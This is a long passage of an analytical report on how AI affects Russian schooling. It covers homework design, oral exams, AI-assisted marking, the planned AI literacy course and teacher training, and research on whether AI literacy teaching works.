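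The strongest argument for Muzaev's view is that schools adapt. Once calculators were common, teachers could spend less time on routine arithmetic and more on choosing the right method. Hardly any pupils now learn to extract a square root by hand or look up a logarithm in a table. By the standards of 1960 these are losses, but few people would call them a decline in education, because machines do the work reliably and pupils have other things to learn. Some tasks that AI now does for pupils, such as formatting a list of references, may come to seem just as unnecessary to learn.

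The history of computers also supports his view that how pupils use a tool matters. The Indian children who solved problems on a computer learned more, while the Romanian children who mostly played games got lower grades. The 2025 PISA results show a similar pattern for AI. Pupils who used it about once a week to help them learn did about as well in science as those who never did, but in most countries pupils who used chatbots for specific school tasks scored lower than those who did not. Weaker pupils may hand over more of their work to chatbots, so the trials of AI tools are better evidence.

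The comparison fails because a chatbot can do more of a pupil's work than a calculator or word processor can. If a pupil has to find how long two pumps take to fill a pool together, a calculator still leaves her to understand the question, see that she must add the pumps' rates rather than their times, and set up the sum. A chatbot can do all of this from a photograph of the page. Similarly, a word processor corrected her spelling, but she still had to decide what to write.

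Russian pupils have long copied from *reshebniki*, collections of ready-made answers to textbook exercises, first in print and then online. A teacher could prevent this by changing the numbers or inventing an essay topic, but AI can answer the new question too, and it can give every pupil in the class a different text.

This also weakens the remedy that looked most promising in Romania, which was for parents to insist on homework. Home computers there seem to have lowered grades mainly by taking time from other activities, so a homework rule could limit the damage. But a pupil with a chatbot can follow that rule and hand in every assignment without doing any of the thinking.

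The grade 4 result for calculators is the historical evidence that best supports the sceptics. It was the only sign of harm, and it appeared where calculators did the arithmetic that pupils were still learning. Schools could deal with this fairly easily by waiting until children had mastered arithmetic before letting them rely on a calculator. It is much harder to find such a point for AI, which can write both a nine-year-old's first paragraph and a school-leaver's final essay. Schools can probably do without teaching square roots by hand, but they have no obvious replacement for writing as a way of learning to build an argument.

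## Which homework and exams still show what a pupil can do alone?

In June 2026, almost five months before his remarks in Murmansk, Muzaev said schools should think of homework assignments "that artificial intelligence will not do instead of the child". He was speaking at the St Petersburg economic forum, in an interview published as RIA Novosti's *Глава Рособрнадзора предложил изменить формат домашних заданий* (2026). He suggested a project, a practical task or having to "learn something", and wanted a format that would interest children or else make them act. Karpova paraphrased "learn something" as learning by heart, which is a fair reading because the verb Muzaev used, *vyuchit*, is the ordinary Russian word for memorising a poem.

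By late 2026 AI can produce almost anything a pupil can hand in, so it is hard to set tasks that AI cannot do. Such tasks are attractive because they need no detector.

### What AI can do with each kind of homework

| Homework | What AI can do | What still requires the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Equations, grammar exercises | Solve them from a photograph and show the working | A similar exercise in class |
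| Essay | Write it in a chosen style, using the pupil's class notes | Writing in class, or answering questions about the argument |
| Project | Find sources, analyse data, write the report, make the slides | Explaining the choices behind it |
| Experiment at home | Plan it, invent measurements, generate a photograph | Repeating a measurement in front of the teacher |
| Poem or dates by heart | Test the pupil during practice | Reciting or answering in class |

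Projects are the weakest of Muzaev's suggestions. A pupil who investigates why the local river floods has to find sources, compare rainfall records and present the results, and an AI agent can do all of this from a short request. A project also lasts for weeks, so it gives the pupil more work to delegate than an ordinary exercise does. Russia's federal standard already requires an individual project in grades 10 and 11, and pupils usually present it at the end. The questions after the presentation help show whether the pupil did the work, because someone who only received finished slides would struggle to explain choices such as leaving out a year of rainfall records.

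Practical tasks are better evidence of what a pupil can do alone if the teacher sees the result. A child asked to record how fast a bean grows can skip planting it, because a chatbot can invent two weeks of believable measurements and an image generator can produce the photograph. Asking the child to bring in the plant solves most of this problem, though parents can still help with such homework, as they did long before AI.

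Learning by heart is the only one of the three that still fully shows what a pupil can do alone, because the pupil has to recite the poem in the classroom. AI can even help the pupil practise recalling the text by testing them line by line. However, a school cannot build much of its teaching on memory, because a pupil can recite Tatyana's letter from *Eugene Onegin* perfectly without knowing why Tatyana wrote it.

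Reciting a poem still shows what a pupil can do alone because a teacher listens to it. If the teacher asked for a written copy instead, the pupil could get one from AI. The tricks that teachers use to make written homework harder for AI don't solve this problem. If an answer must be handwritten, a pupil can copy it out from a chatbot. A question about yesterday's class discussion used to be difficult for a chatbot, but a pupil can now photograph the board and upload it with the question.

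Experienced markers do not reliably notice AI-written work. In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading in England submitted answers written by GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions and, on average, gave them higher marks than real students' answers. School essays are easier to write than these answers, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

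Muzaev also wants homework to interest the child, which could work even where AI can do the task. A pupil who really wants to know whether beans grow faster in the dark has no reason to invent the measurements. But teachers have always wanted homework to be interesting, and no single project will interest all 25 pupils in a class. Some necessary practice is also dull, such as solving enough quadratic equations for the method to become automatic.

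### Checking the pupil instead of the text

The simplest alternative is for pupils to read the chapter or watch the explanation at home, then write in class, by hand or on a computer without internet access. The teacher gives out the question at the start of the lesson and collects the work at the end. A pupil who had a chatbot summarise the chapter still has to write every sentence alone.

Writing one 45-minute essay a month in class takes up about nine lessons over a school year. It also changes what the teacher measures, because pupils writing under a time limit cannot look for sources or return to a draft a week later to improve it. Slow writers and pupils with dysgraphia, a disorder that affects writing, need extra time or a keyboard.

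The check can be much shorter in mathematics. The teacher sets ten problems as homework and begins the next lesson with a quiz on two of them, with the numbers changed. A pupil who solved the ten at home should manage the two in a few minutes. The teacher doesn't need to mark the homework, so a pupil who copies it gets no credit and misses the practice for the quiz.

An oral defence does the same for longer work. The teacher reads the essay beforehand and picks one choice the pupil made, such as discussing the duel in *Eugene Onegin* before the letter. The pupil explains that choice, and the teacher then changes something and asks what would follow, for example whether the argument would still hold if Onegin had refused to fight. If the pupil can't answer, the fairest response is to have them write a short piece on the same subject in class, since the cause could be nerves or having used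 AI.

Three minutes with each of 25 pupils would take 75 minutes, which is too long for every assignment. Instead, the teacher can question a few pupils chosen at random. If a class has n pupils and the teacher questions m of them after each assignment, a pupil's chance of having to defend at least one of k assignments is

P = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

If a teacher picks three of 25 pupils at random to question about each assignment, a pupil has a 12% chance of being picked for any one assignment and about a 72% chance of being picked at least once in ten. The questioning takes nine minutes each time. Pupils who know they may be picked have a reason to understand what they hand in.

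However, a pupil can let a chatbot write the essay, study it for 20 minutes and defend it well. The teacher may not mind much if the purpose was to learn about the novel. But if it was to practise writing, only supervised writing would reveal that the pupil skipped the practice.

Drafts give some evidence that a pupil wrote an essay. If the pupil writes in an online document that saves earlier versions, the teacher can check whether the essay was written sentence by sentence or pasted in all at once. This makes cheating slower, but a pupil can still retype a chatbot's essay from a second screen, and some programs imitate human typing, including pauses and corrections. Few teachers have time to replay 25 essays. Drafts are more useful for teaching, because a teacher can comment on an early version while the pupil can still change it.

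The University of Sydney in Australia separates supervised from unsupervised work in its "two-lane" approach to assessment. In the secure lane, staff supervise students and decide whether they may use AI. In the open lane, students may use it freely, as the university accepts that it cannot control AI use in work done at home. In the 2025 paper *Talk Is Cheap*, three Australian researchers, Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu, gave the reasoning behind such designs. They argued that instructions such as "use AI only for planning" depend on students' obedience, while a change to the task itself, such as moving it into a supervised room, does not.

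To apply this, a school would list what pupils must be able to do without help, such as writing a clear paragraph or solving a linear equation, and test those things in class. It would allow AI in homework but give homework little weight in the grade. Suppose a pupil gets 5, the top mark in Russia, for homework that AI did, and 3 for work in class. If each counts for half, the pupil's average is 4. If homework counts for a fifth, the average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, which is closer to what the pupil can do alone.

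Some pupils may stop doing homework that hardly counts, which would harm those who need the practice most. Short quizzes on the same material reduce this risk, but they mean more testing in school, which parents could reasonably dislike. I expect the split to work better in the upper grades, where pupils have exams to prepare for, than with ten-year-olds.

### Russia's oral exams

Russia already examines all its ninth-graders orally. Since 2019 they have had to pass an interview in Russian before they can sit the OGE. The standard interview takes about 15 minutes, and the pupil reads a text aloud, retells it, speaks on a topic and answers a teacher's questions. It is marked pass or fail. In the EGE foreign-language exams, candidates can take a speaking part worth up to 20 of the 100 points. They speak to a computer, and experts mark the recordings later.

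History comes next. The oral exam will begin in 2028 and, like the Russian interview, ninth-graders will need it for admission to the OGE, said Oksana Reshetnikova, who heads the institute that develops the state exams, according to Kommersant's *Рособрнадзор протестирует три схемы устного экзамена по истории* (2026). In October and November 2026, at least 4,000 ninth-graders in 30 regions tried it out in three formats, all with an audio recording. Petrov (2026) described them for Vesti in *Рособрнадзор определил три варианта для апробации устного экзамена по истории*:

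- A history teacher examines the pupil, who has the tasks on paper, and asks further questions.
- Any teacher listens to the answers to the paper tasks but asks nothing.
- The pupil gets the tasks on a computer, and nobody asks further questions.

Leading history teachers in Orel acted as examiners and markers and commented on the question wording, time limits and marking criteria, according to Uchitelskaya Gazeta's *В Орле опробовали три модели устного экзамена по истории* (2026).

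The format with the history teacher is the best protection against AI. A pupil can memorise a chatbot's answer about the reforms of Alexander II, but not the answer to a question the teacher thinks of on the spot. This format is also the hardest to standardise, since one teacher will ask an easy question and another a hard one. The computer format treats all pupils alike and doesn't need a history teacher in the room. But because it has no follow-up questions, it mostly tests how well pupils can present what they have prepared, and a hidden earpiece would help them about as much as in a written exam.

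Muzaev's plans for the EGE are longer-term. In July he said that "the time has come" to develop an oral part for humanities subjects and introduce it gradually by 2030, as Agranovich (2026) reported in *Устная часть и практикумы*. She presented the idea as one of the agency's improvements to the EGE, made in response to calls to abolish it, and mentioned AI only later, in connection with cheating. Several regions will also try out practical tasks in EGE physics and chemistry in 2027. Muzaev expected these to take several years to introduce because the agency must first check which schools have suitable laboratories.

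On 17 November Muzaev predicted that AI would shift assessment, including the EGE, towards oral and practical tasks. A week later he said there was no question of oral exams in new subjects "in the coming years", since the history trial alone would take several years, according to RIA Novosti's *Рособрнадзор не планирует расширять перечень устных экзаменов* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the shift is very slow. A pupil now in grade 9 will probably leave school before most of it happens.

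Oral exams would also do far more to limit AI use in subjects where marks depend on essays and projects that pupils write at home than they would in the EGE. EGE candidates already work without phones and under cameras.

### Which countries are moving to oral exams?

Muzaev said that some countries were moving from tests to oral exams, but he did not name them. Several European school systems rely on oral exams, but these predate chatbots. Italian school-leavers finish with an oral exam before a panel, and Danish and Norwegian pupils also take orals. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, France introduced its *grand oral*, in which school-leavers present a question they have prepared and then discuss it with two examiners. The aim was to teach pupils to speak well.

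Universities offer clearer examples of a response to AI. Australia's university regulator has urged them to include assessments in which staff can be sure who did the work, and oral exams are one way to do this. In the United States, individual teachers have led the change. Engineering teachers at the University of California, San Diego, began adding short oral exams to large courses during the pandemic, when written exams had moved online, so their original concern was cheating in online exams rather than AI.

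Many American universities have chosen pen and paper instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of "blue books", the booklets used for handwritten exams, had risen by 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley. Handwritten exams are cheaper than oral ones and keep AI out nearly as well. Muzaev was right that some institutions are turning to oral exams, but these examples do not show that countries in general are doing so.

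Oral exams would also partly return Russia to an older system. Soviet pupils drew a numbered ticket, prepared for a few minutes and answered its questions aloud, and many Russian universities still examine students this way. The EGE replaced much of this system in schools and admissions, partly because an examiner who knows the candidate can do a favour or take a bribe.

### Reliability, bias, nerves and time

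An oral exam is reliable if a pupil would get about the same mark with another examiner and other questions. *Achieving Acceptable Reliability in Oral Examinations* (Val Wass and colleagues, 2003) measured this in the exam for British family doctors. Each of 896 candidates took two 20-minute orals with different pairs of examiners. Differences between candidates explained only 41% of the variation in scores. The choice of topics explained 32%, and the examiners and other error accounted for the remaining 27%.

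The reliability of the two orals together was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.8 that Wass and colleagues had set as their standard. Longer exams are more reliable because lucky and unlucky questions even out. If r is the reliability of an exam, the usual estimate for one that is k times as long is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Doubling the exam from two orals to four would raise its reliability from 0.65 to (2 × 0.65) / (1 + 0.65) ≈ 0.79, close to the study's own figure of 0.78. The examiners were trained and had planned their questions together. A single 15-minute conversation with a busy history teacher would probably be less reliable. That matters little for a pass/fail interview with an easy pass mark, but a great deal for a score that decides university admission.

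In oral exams, examiners also see and hear the person they are marking. Thomas Breda and Mélina Hillion (2016) compared anonymous written papers with oral results for about 100,000 candidates in French exams for teaching posts. In mathematics, physics and philosophy, which have few women, women ranked about 10 percentiles higher relative to men in the orals than in the written papers. In literature and languages, which have many women, men gained 3 to 5 percentiles. Examiners apparently favoured whichever sex was in the minority, since women being better at speaking than writing would not explain the men's gains.

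Schoolteachers may have other biases, for example against pupils with a strong accent or a reputation for trouble. The audio recordings in the Russian trial help because a second marker from another school can listen without knowing the pupil, though that marker will still hear an accent.

Nerves are a real drawback of oral exams, but they need not lower marks. Mark Huxham and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 99 biology students in Scotland to answer the same questions either aloud or in writing. Those who answered aloud got clearly better marks, even though students tended to be more nervous about oral assessment. One reason may be that an examiner can rephrase a question that a student has misunderstood. But these were university students, and average marks don't show how the format affects each person. A teenager who stammers or is still learning Russian may know the answer but be unable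 to say it in time.

The commonest objection is time. For one class,

25 pupils × 15 minutes = 375 minutes = 6.25 hours,

or 12.5 examiner-hours if two adults examine each pupil. The comparison with a written exam is less lopsided than it looks. One teacher can supervise a 45-minute essay for the whole class, but marking it at ten minutes a script takes more than four hours, so the total is about five. An oral with one examiner who decides the mark immediately takes only slightly longer. The real difficulties are the second examiner and the other 24 pupils, who need a lesson with somebody else while they wait.

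If about 1.5 million ninth-graders each took a 15-minute history exam with one adult, the exams would take 375,000 hours of staff time, or 750,000 with two adults per pupil. Russian schools already manage something similar once a year for the Russian-language interview, but they could not do it for every essay.

AI might make oral exams much cheaper. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, had a voice AI examine 36 students on a business course. He had noticed that some students who handed in excellent written work could not explain it when questioned in class. The exams lasted 25 minutes on average and cost about 42 cents per student, including marking by several AI models. In a survey afterwards, 70% of students who replied agreed that the exam tested their real understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written one, and only 13% preferred it. A school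 would still need an adult in the room, because a pupil alone with an AI examiner could get the answers from another AI.

### When AI does the marking

On 17 November 2026 Muzaev told parents about an experiment that might save teachers some of this time, in which AI checks homework, class tests and the VPR, and teachers make the final decision on marks. He said the regulator has "a dialogue with leading universities, companies" in which it is "already trying" such checks (Kryukov, 2026, *В Рособрнадзоре рассказали об эксперименте по проверке домашних заданий с помощью ИИ*).

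Neither Kryukov nor Life.ru's *Контрольные проверит нейросеть?* (2026) named a partner, a region or the number of schools. The words "dialogue" and "trying" could describe anything from a laboratory test on a few hundred of pupils' old test papers to a trial in real classrooms. Neither source gave the figure parents would most need, which is how often the AI's marks matched the teachers'.

A computer already marks the short answers in the EGE, and a human expert then verifies them. Muzaev told the same meeting that AI "does not cope" with marking extended answers, so the teacher's decision has priority, Churilova reported. This is a problem for the experiment because short answers, which are easy to mark automatically, take teachers little time. The essays and long solutions that take much longer are the ones Muzaev thinks AI cannot yet mark.

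American research from 2024 partly supports him. Tamara Tate and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared ChatGPT with trained markers on about 1,800 school essays, using a six-point scale. In the best batch, ChatGPT came within one point of the human mark 89% of the time. It gave exactly the same mark only about 40% of the time, but human markers also often disagreed, with two of them giving the same mark about 50% of the time.

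Researchers at ETS, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Its average mark was 2.8 out of 6, while human markers averaged 3.7. The gap was slightly wider for essays by Asian American pupils. If a model marks everyone too low, a school can add a point to every mark, but it can correct a penalty on one group only if it knows to look for it. Today's models are much stronger than those in either study, and their marks may well be closer to teachers' marks. They would still need to be tested on pupils' work in Russian, much of it handwritten by 12-year-olds.

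"Within one point" would be a poor measure for such a test. Russian teachers mostly give 3, 4 or 5. A program that gave every pupil a 4 without reading anything would always be within one point of those marks. Researchers avoid this trap with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

where larger differences between two marks count for more. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the program that always gives a 4 gets 0. Rosobrnadzor could publish this figure for each subject, next to the same figure for two teachers marking the same scripts.

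Even when teachers have the final say, the easiest thing is to accept the AI's mark if they see it first and have 100 scripts to get through. Turkish teachers who received an AI assistant barely revised the materials it generated, and the same could happen with marks. Having teachers mark a random tenth of the scripts before seeing the AI's marks would show whether they still agree with it, and would take much less time than marking everything twice.

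Two Russian educators set different limits on the use of AI in teachers' work. Vsevolod Lukhovitsky, a council member of the teachers' union Uchitel, opposed any AI checking of homework, according to Life.ru's *«Нормальный учитель вдумывается»* ("A normal teacher thinks it through", 2026). Shortly after Muzaev's visit to Murmansk, Lenta.ru's *Способность ИИ заменить учителя оценили* (2026) reported that Danil Fedorovykh of the Higher School of Economics thought AI could not replace teachers where marks are at stake but could take over routine work and help with feedback. Fedorovykh's position fits the evidence better. A clumsy comment does less damage than a wrong mark, and in the German trial of feedback on English essays, pupils did about as well with comments from GPT-4 as with comments from their teachers.

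Some schools may not wait for the regulator. On 4 December the online school Shkolkovo announced that it and a department of the Grozny mayor's office had used AI to check pupils' final essays in Russian. CNews's *Сочинения ЕГЭ впервые в России проверили с помощью ИИ* (2026) called them EGE essays, but the final essay is a separate pass/fail essay that eleventh-graders write to qualify for the exams. A pass/fail decision is easier for AI than a score out of 100, although a wrong fail could keep a pupil out of the EGE until a resit.

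The VPR may be the most promising place for AI marking. Schools usually mark these tests themselves, which tempts them to be generous. Marking the tests again with software that has no information about the school could reveal where marks are too high. AI marking is least promising for homework, because even perfect marking wouldn't show what a pupil can do if a chatbot wrote the answers.

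## How is Russia teaching pupils to use AI, and does such teaching work?

In Murmansk, Muzaev said that adults need to teach children to use AI as a helper. By then the Education Ministry had already begun organising such teaching and had announced a new school course, a training programme for teachers and a Russian AI model for schools.

Such teaching generally aims for **AI literacy**, which means knowing how AI works, where it errs, and when and how to use it. Pupils can learn the first two from a textbook, but knowing when to use AI is closer to a habit, and Muzaev's advice depends on that habit.

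### What the new course covers

The course, "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security", is meant for grades 5 to 11. On 11 November 2026 Kravtsov launched a pilot in more than a thousand schools with an open lesson in Moscow on communicating safely with AI, Uchitelskaya Gazeta reported. Russia has roughly 40,000 schools, so the pilot reaches about one in 40.

A ministry document from October recommends half an hour a week in grades 5 and 6 and one hour a week in grades 7 to 11, according to RIA Novosti. A Russian school year has about 34 teaching weeks, so a child who enters grade 5 when the course goes national would receive

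2 × 17 + 5 × 34 = 204 hours

by the end of grade 11. A pupil entering grade 11 that year would get 34. The youngest pupils get the least time each week. The same document recommends a full hour a week of financial literacy from grade 2.

Maxim Kostenko, a ministry expert who heads an institute for teaching content and methods, gave the fullest list of topics, which Regions.ru took from the news agency TASS. He said pupils will learn to recognise deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI), resist internet fraud and protect their personal data. They will also study the history of neural networks, Russian researchers' contributions to it, the uses of AI in medicine and industry, and the law and ethics of using AI. The lessons are meant to develop critical thinking. Valentin Klimov, an institute director at the nuclear university MEPhI, told Vesti that the course is practical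 and explains how neural networks answer questions.

None of these officials and experts said how many lessons each topic gets, but the ministry's press service told RIA Novosti that a significant part of the course would be about countering internet fraud, including fraud that uses AI. Kravtsov also named cyberthreats and fraud among the risks pupils would study.

These descriptions contain little about studying with AI. According to Uchitelskaya Gazeta, the ministry wants pupils to see AI as a "tool and helper", which is almost Muzaev's phrase. But nobody describing the course mentioned lessons on using AI for homework, or on when a pupil should attempt a problem alone before asking a chatbot. The detailed programme may include them, but from the public descriptions, this looks mainly like a course on safety and general knowledge.

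The emphasis on safety is reasonable, because fraud can cost a family its savings and the Russians whom Avito Rabota polled also made safety their first priority. However, a pupil who answers every question about deepfakes correctly could still hand in an AI-generated essay.

The textbooks come from the AI Alliance, an industry association whose founders include Sberbank and Yandex. Both companies make chatbots and gain if children get used to them. Kravtsov said that the alliance had developed books for grades 5 to 11 and that the ministry had reviewed them. An accurate textbook could still say too little about when not to use a chatbot. There is no evidence that these books do this, but the conflict of interest is a good reason for teachers with no ties to the industry to also review them.

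Besides the course, schools have had an extracurricular programme called "Artificial Intelligence" since 2024, also starting in grade 5, and Kravtsov said in October that programmes in informatics, technology, biology, and security and defence would cover AI, RIA Novosti reported. From September 2027, all pupils in grades 10 and 11 will learn to apply AI in their studies and daily lives, according to RIA Novosti's *Все старшеклассники с 2027 года будут осваивать искусственный интеллект* (2026). Kostenko told the agency that the ability to use AI is now one of the "metasubject" results, Vesti reported. These are skills that pupils should acquire across all subjects.

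That change could matter more than the weekly course, because it gives history and chemistry teachers a reason to discuss AI in the subjects where pupils use it. A history teacher can show a class what a chatbot's summary of the Decembrist revolt leaves out. The new requirement, as Kostenko described it, concerns the ability to use AI, but pupils also need to be able to resist using it.

### When it starts, and whether it is compulsory

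Between August and November, officials and news reports gave three different dates for the national start.

| Date of statement (2026) | Who spoke | Planned start in all schools |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | TASS report | November 2026 |
| 9 October | Kravtsov | September 2027 |
| 10 October | Ministry press service | January 2027 |
| 11 and 20 November | Kravtsov | 1 September 2027 |

Under the August plan, which Regions.ru reported, every school was to begin in the second quarter of the current school year, but that quarter became the start of the pilot instead. The press service gave the January date a day after Vesti quoted Kravtsov as saying "next September", and several outlets repeated the January date.

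Kravtsov's latest statement, made to Vesti on 20 November, explains the confusion. He said the ministry planned to widen the pilot from 1 January 2027 and introduce the subject in all schools, on Wednesdays, from 1 September 2027. Vedomosti's *Кравцов объявил о введении курса по ИИ в школах с 1 сентября* (2026) had given the same September date nine days earlier. Kostenko said the teaching will be introductory until the end of this school year.

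Kravtsov called the course "compulsory" in October, but the October document describes the hours as a recommended norm. The course is an extracurricular activity, which in Russia means a class that is part of the school's programme but separate from the ordinary subjects. Vesti reported that it will appear in the timetable in the same way as "Conversations about Important Things", a weekly patriotic class that schools have held since 2022.

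These statements are consistent if every school must offer the course but has some freedom in how to arrange it. They leave unclear whether a family can refuse. Some parents kept their children out of the patriotic classes, arguing that they were extracurricular, and parents could make the same argument here. The minister also did not say whether pupils will get marks. A course without marks is less stressful, but teenagers with exams coming may give it little attention.

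### Training for teachers

More than 250,000 teachers can take a training programme called "Artificial Intelligence in the Teacher's Work" this school year, Agranovich reported in October. The Education Ministry, the Digital Ministry and the State University of Education organise it, and Yandex specialists wrote the content. Teachers apply through the state services website.

Spread evenly, the programme would reach about six teachers in every school, or somewhat under a quarter of all Russian schoolteachers. RIA Novosti presented it as preparation for the new course, but the title suggests that it is mainly about how teachers use AI in their own work. That skill only partly overlaps with teaching pupils to use AI. For example, a teacher can learn to generate a decent worksheet in ten minutes without learning how to help a 12-year-old ask for a hint instead of the answer.

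Such training can save teachers time. *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (National Foundation for Educational Research, 2024) reported a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. Teachers who received ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31% less time planning lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds than those who worked without AI, a saving of about 25 minutes a week. A panel that compared samples of the two groups' materials found no difference in quality.

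The trial did not test what the pupils learned, and the example of the Turkish teachers who barely revised their AI-generated materials suggests that saving time may not help a class. The Education Ministry says that AI is only the teacher's helper and that the teacher is responsible for the result. Whether teachers act on this will depend on how much of the course they spend checking and correcting AI's work.

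Yandex also has an interest in the training. If the examples use Yandex's tools, teachers will probably use those tools in class, even if better ones are available.

Artem Lapyshov, an informatics teacher in the town of Balakovo, told Agranovich that children learn to use neural networks easily but often don't view them critically. The HSE survey's findings broadly fit his description, which suggests that teachers need little help showing pupils how to operate the tools.

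### A Russian AI model for schools

On 6 December Kravtsov said that the ministry was working on a specialised AI model for school education with the Digital Ministry and Sber, the technology group built around Sberbank. The president ordered the work, and they plan to present the model in September 2027, RIA Novosti reported. Less than a month earlier Kravtsov had expected to present it by the end of the current school year, according to Kommersant, so the planned presentation has been delayed by about a summer.

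Officials have said little about its design. They call it "sovereign", which presumably means that Russia will control the model and the computers it runs on. Kravtsov said in November that it should be safe for children and supplement traditional schooling. He did not say

- whether it will give complete answers or only hints,
- which subjects and grades it will cover,
- whether Sber will build it on its existing GigaChat model,
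- what it will record about each child, and who will see those records.

The first of these matters most for learning, because an ordinary chatbot lowered Turkish pupils' exam marks but a version that gave hints did not. Records matter for privacy, but teachers could also use them to see whether a pupil had asked for an explanation or pasted in the whole exercise.

If the school's official model refuses to write essays, pupils can still get them from another app, and many already prefer ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Since the official model can't compete by doing pupils' work for them, it will have to be more useful than its rivals for honest work, for example by using the class's textbook and the topic it is currently studying.

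Kravtsov told RIA Novosti that Sirius "may" serve as a place to try out the model. Sirius, on the Black Sea near Sochi, is best known for its centre for gifted children. It has good laboratories and teachers, so engineers could find faults there quickly. But the centre's pupils competed for their places, so a trial with them would not show whether the model helps a bored 13-year-old who is behind in algebra. A trial in ordinary schools would show this if it included a test taken without AI.

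Sber would gain users, experience and probably public money from the model, and State Duma deputy Yaroslav Nilov's bill on approved AI systems could increase its advantage. Sber is a sensible partner because it has experience building large models, but it should not be the only one to judge whether its product works.

### Does teaching change what pupils do?

Pupils' answers about whether they understand AI are a poor guide to what they can do with it, although asking them is the easiest way to evaluate a lesson. In *Investigating Middle School Students Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT for Science Investigation*, Abdelghani and colleagues (2025) had 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 solve science problems with the chatbot. Many asked vague questions and had trouble judging the replies. Pupils who rated their own understanding and use of ChatGPT more highly tended to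 be worse at both asking questions and judging replies.

Knowing about AI does not guarantee good judgement among adults either. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points on average, and those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how they had done. This correlation does not show that learning about AI made anyone overconfident, but it is a reason not to treat a rise in confidence after a course as evidence that the course worked.

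Pupils can learn facts about AI, and tests of knowledge measure this better than self-ratings do. In an exploratory study published by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, 25 American middle-school pupils understood the main concepts better after a summer workshop on how AI works, its ethics and careers in it. The group was small and made up of children willing to spend part of their summer on AI, so the result is weak evidence about compulsory classes. More importantly, the test did not cover how the pupils later used chatbots for homework.

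An Estonian experiment addressed that question more directly. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year secondary school pupils to two groups. One group first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT suggestions, half of which were wrong.

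The pupils accepted wrong suggestions 52% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore more of the correct suggestions.

A simple measure separates the two:

discernment = share of correct suggestions accepted − share of wrong suggestions accepted.

Suppose a class accepts 90% of correct AI suggestions and 50% of wrong ones before a lesson, and 75% and 45% afterwards. The pupils now accept fewer wrong suggestions, which a school might report as a success. But they have become worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, as the gap between the two rates has fallen from 40 to 30 points. Tests of AI literacy should therefore include correct answers from AI as well as errors.

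One short text is a weak form of teaching, and a course of 34 hours a year might work better. The Estonian result is still a reason to be wary of teaching that consists mostly of explanation, and schools with untrained staff are likely to teach a new subject that way.

Brief training can also increase the use of AI. In *Training for Technology* (2026), Chen and Bao gave 164 law students a practice exam and randomly varied whether they could use an AI model and whether they first had about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who chose to use AI from 26% to 41%, and trained students scored about a third of a letter grade higher than untrained students with the same access. But they used AI during the exam, so the higher scores show that they worked better with the tool, not that they had learned more law. More use is not obviously a benefit for a school whose pupils already use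 AI every week.

#### Fraud and deepfakes

The security half of the Russian course has somewhat better evidence, though mostly from adults. In *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short kinds of teaching on 1,200 Americans, including pictures of typical flaws, a game and practice with feedback. The best raised people's ability to tell fake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without making them distrust real images. However, lists of flaws go out of date quickly. For example, advice to count the fingers in an image, which was useful in 2023, is now nearly useless.

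People in such experiments know that some of the pictures are fake. Training helps much less against fraud, which comes without warning. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated fraudulent emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for them only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

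Children may learn such habits more easily than busy hospital staff, but the ministry should not assume so. It could test this cheaply by sending pupils a harmless imitation of a scam message a month after the lesson, with their parents' consent.

#### Practising the habit

Teaching seems to change behaviour more when pupils practise the behaviour itself. The best example is *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg and colleagues, 2022), a study of 499 pupils in government classes in an American school district. Some had six 50-minute lessons on judging websites, in which they practised leaving an unfamiliar site to see what other sources said about it, as professional fact-checkers do. When all the pupils later judged sites on the live internet, those who had taken the lessons improved more than the others.

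A chatbot is a harder case because it often gives an answer with no site for pupils to leave, but a teacher could copy the method. A class might solve five equations with a chatbot's full solutions open and five similar ones with only hints, then take a quiz on both kinds without help the following Monday. Pupils who did worse on the first kind would see in their own marks that copying had hurt their learning, which may persuade them more than a paragraph in a textbook. The idea is plausible, but no published trial appears to have tested it.

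It would also address a problem that lessons about AI's mistakes miss. Today's chatbots are nearly always right about school mathematics. A pupil who has learned to check every answer can check the solution to her equation, find that it is correct and copy it without practising how to solve equations.

A pupil who has been taught not to copy still has a reason to do so when three assignments are due the next day. People who know they should exercise often don't. Teaching will probably do more in schools that also check in class what pupils can do, because following the advice is then in the pupils' own interest.

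None of the studies above tested whether lessons about AI helped pupils to write or calculate better on their own afterwards, which is the result Muzaev's advice is meant to produce. The lack of such tests remains the largest gap in the evidence on AI literacy.

### How to measure progress

Officials have so far described progress by counting schools and teachers. A measure of what pupils can do needs a definition of AI literacy that is precise enough to test. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft of one in May 2025, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, with support from Code.org, an American charity that has had large donations from technology companies. The draft sets out 22 competences for primary and secondary pupils in four areas:

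| Area | What a pupil does | An example from schoolwork |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging with AI | Recognises AI and judges its output | Finds the invented date in a summary |
| Creating with AI | Works with AI and refines the result | Uses comments on a draft to rewrite a paragraph |
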